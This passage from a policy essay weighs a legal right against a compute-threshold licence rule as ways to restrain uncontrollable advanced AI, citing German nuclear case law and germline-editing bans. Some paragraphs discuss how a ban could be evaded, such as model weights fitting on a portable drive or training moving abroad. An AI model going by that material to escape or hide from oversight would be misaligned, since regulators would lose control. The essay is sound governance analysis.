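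The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement mentions no right. It is closer to China's guidelines on heritable editing than to Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, because evidence of safety would remove one of the reasons for the ban. People can also stop insisting on such a condition, as scientists did within three years of demanding a broad consensus on germline editing.

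### A right and a licence rule

It is easier to see what a right could contribute by drafting one. A one-sentence version might be: *Everyone has the right not to be endangered by an AI system that nobody can reliably control.* A licence rule might be: *Nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train an AI system without a licence from the national AI regulator.*

A company that wanted to train a model in Sweden using 3 × 10^26 operations would need to run about 71,000 of the chips described above for four months.

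| | The right | The licence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds a claim? | Everyone | No individual |
| Who has the duty? | The sentence does not say | Whoever trains the model |
| What triggers it? | A lack of reliable control | The planned amount of computation |
| Can anyone observe the trigger before harm occurs? | Only with tests that experts dispute | Yes, from chip orders and electricity use |
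| Who decides? | A court, if it accepts the claimant | The regulator, then a court on appeal |
| What is the remedy? | An order, perhaps after training has finished | No licence, no training |

The hardest part of using the right is proving that its trigger has been met. A resident of Stockholm who sued in the first month would have to prove that the company will be unable to control a model that does not exist yet. The company would reply that it has controlled its previous models well enough, and both sides would find respectable experts. OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score, and in this case the four months would be over by the time the court had heard the experts.

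Better drafting would help with the other gaps. The sentence could place the duty on the developer, and the law could let associations sue, as the European Court of Human Rights did in the Swiss women's case. The legislature could also define "reliable control" as passing certain tests. But each change makes the right look more like the licence rule.

The licence rule has a clear trigger, but the trigger only roughly matches the danger. The rule would cover a huge model that predicts the weather, yet it would not cover a dangerous model if the company found a method four times as efficient and needed only 7.5 × 10^25 operations. Nobody could complain about the dangerous model, because the company would have broken no rule. The main advantage of the right is that it would still apply to that model.

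The licence rule also does not specify when the regulator should refuse a licence. A regulator that weighed risks against benefits might approve a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone if it expected the model to cure enough diseases. With about eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 expected deaths. The regulator could not measure a probability like this, so its decision would depend heavily on whose estimate it believed.

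### Letting the right set the limit

German nuclear law suggests how to combine the two. It allows the authorities to license a reactor only if its operator has taken the precautions that the current state of science and technology requires. In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, on a new type of reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court found this rule compatible with the state's duty to protect life because the rule required the best possible protection against danger. But the court held that the constitution does not require absolute certainty, since hardly any technology could then be licensed. It said people have to live with the risk that remains once scientists can, for practical purposes, rule out an accident. A year later, in *Mülheim-Kärlich*, the court confirmed that a woman living near a planned reactor could rely on her own right to life in a dispute over its licence, although she lost.

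An AI law on this model could work as follows:

1. The law states the right and makes it a limit on what the regulator may approve.
2. Anyone who wants to train a model above the compute threshold must apply for a licence. The regulator can also require one for a smaller model that it has reason to think is dangerous.
3. The applicant has to show, through tests by outsiders, that it can control the model. The regulator may not accept economic benefits as a substitute.
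4. The developer stops at fixed points during training for further tests.
5. Recognised associations can challenge a licence in court, and training waits until a judge has at least decided whether the challenge is serious.

The right would prevent the regulator from trading a risk to everyone's life against a company's revenue, and it would give outsiders a way to object if the regulator became too close to the industry. The association could bring a challenge without finding a victim, and courts would review a decision about one application, with a file of evidence, instead of assessing AI development in general.

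The arrangement depends heavily on the third step. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a cooling system fails, but AI developers do not fully understand why their models behave as they do, so it may be impossible to rule out a loss of control even for practical purposes. An honest regulator would then refuse every application, and the licence rule would operate as a ban. A ban may be the correct result, but a legislature that wants one should say so. If it wants the regulator to grant some licences, it would have to specify how much doubt is tolerable, which would bring back the weighing of risks that the right was meant to limit. Developers would also invoke their own rights, which in the United States might well be free-speech rights.

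A hybrid in one country cannot stop a company from developing AI in another. If Sweden refused the licence, the company could rent the same 71,000 chips abroad. National law can protect people from a dangerous factory because the factory stays where it is, whereas AI development can move.

### How similar is heritable editing?

Bans on human germline editing are the most encouraging precedent for a ban on dangerous AI, because almost no gene-edited children have been born. But favourable conditions may have helped those bans more than their wording did, and AI lacks several of those conditions.

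| Condition | Heritable editing | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Small so far | Very large |
| Capable actors | Many, if safety does not matter | Few at the frontier |
| Visibility of a breach | Low | High while training a large model, low afterwards |
| Substitutes | Embryo screening, for most couples | Existing models, for some purposes |
| Military value | Almost none | Large |

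A government that banned better AI models would face far more opposition than the signatories of the Oviedo Convention faced over heritable editing in 1997, when hardly anyone could have sold an edited embryo. In November 2026 Anthropic set terms for selling up to $64.35 billion of shares to the public, EconoTimes reported, and investors who buy those shares will presumably expect better models. No fertility company has comparable money at stake in heritable editing.

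Fewer actors can build frontier AI than can edit the human germline, which is an advantage for AI control, at least for now. He Jiankui needed only a small team, whereas a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train. Barnett notes that a handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so chip makers could help enforce a ban on AI as fertility clinics help enforce the germline ban. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This advantage will shrink if training becomes as efficient as the higher estimates suggest.

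A large training run is also easier to see than an edited embryo, because it needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. A finished model is easier to hide than a training run. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips may be enough to run it. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so.

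Substitutes help the AI ban less than they help the germline ban. Embryo screening leaves most couples with little reason to want editing. Existing AI models can do a lot of useful work, and under Barnett's plan people could keep using them. But a company that wants to discover drugs faster than its competitors will not be satisfied with a model its competitors also have.

The most serious difference between embryo editing and advanced AI is probably military value. Armed forces have little use for edited embryos, which would take about twenty years to become soldiers. Advanced AI could help them much sooner, and President Trump's administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears falling behind China. Governments may also refuse to let rivals inspect the chips in their military data centres. The Council of Europe was able to obtain signatures for its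 AI convention while leaving out defence, but a treaty to prevent dangerous AI would have to cover armed forces because they have the strongest reasons to want it.

A single failure would also matter more for a ban on uncontrollable AI. China could still toughen its law after He Jiankui's experiment, but if the AI ban failed once, there might be no opportunity to tighten it.
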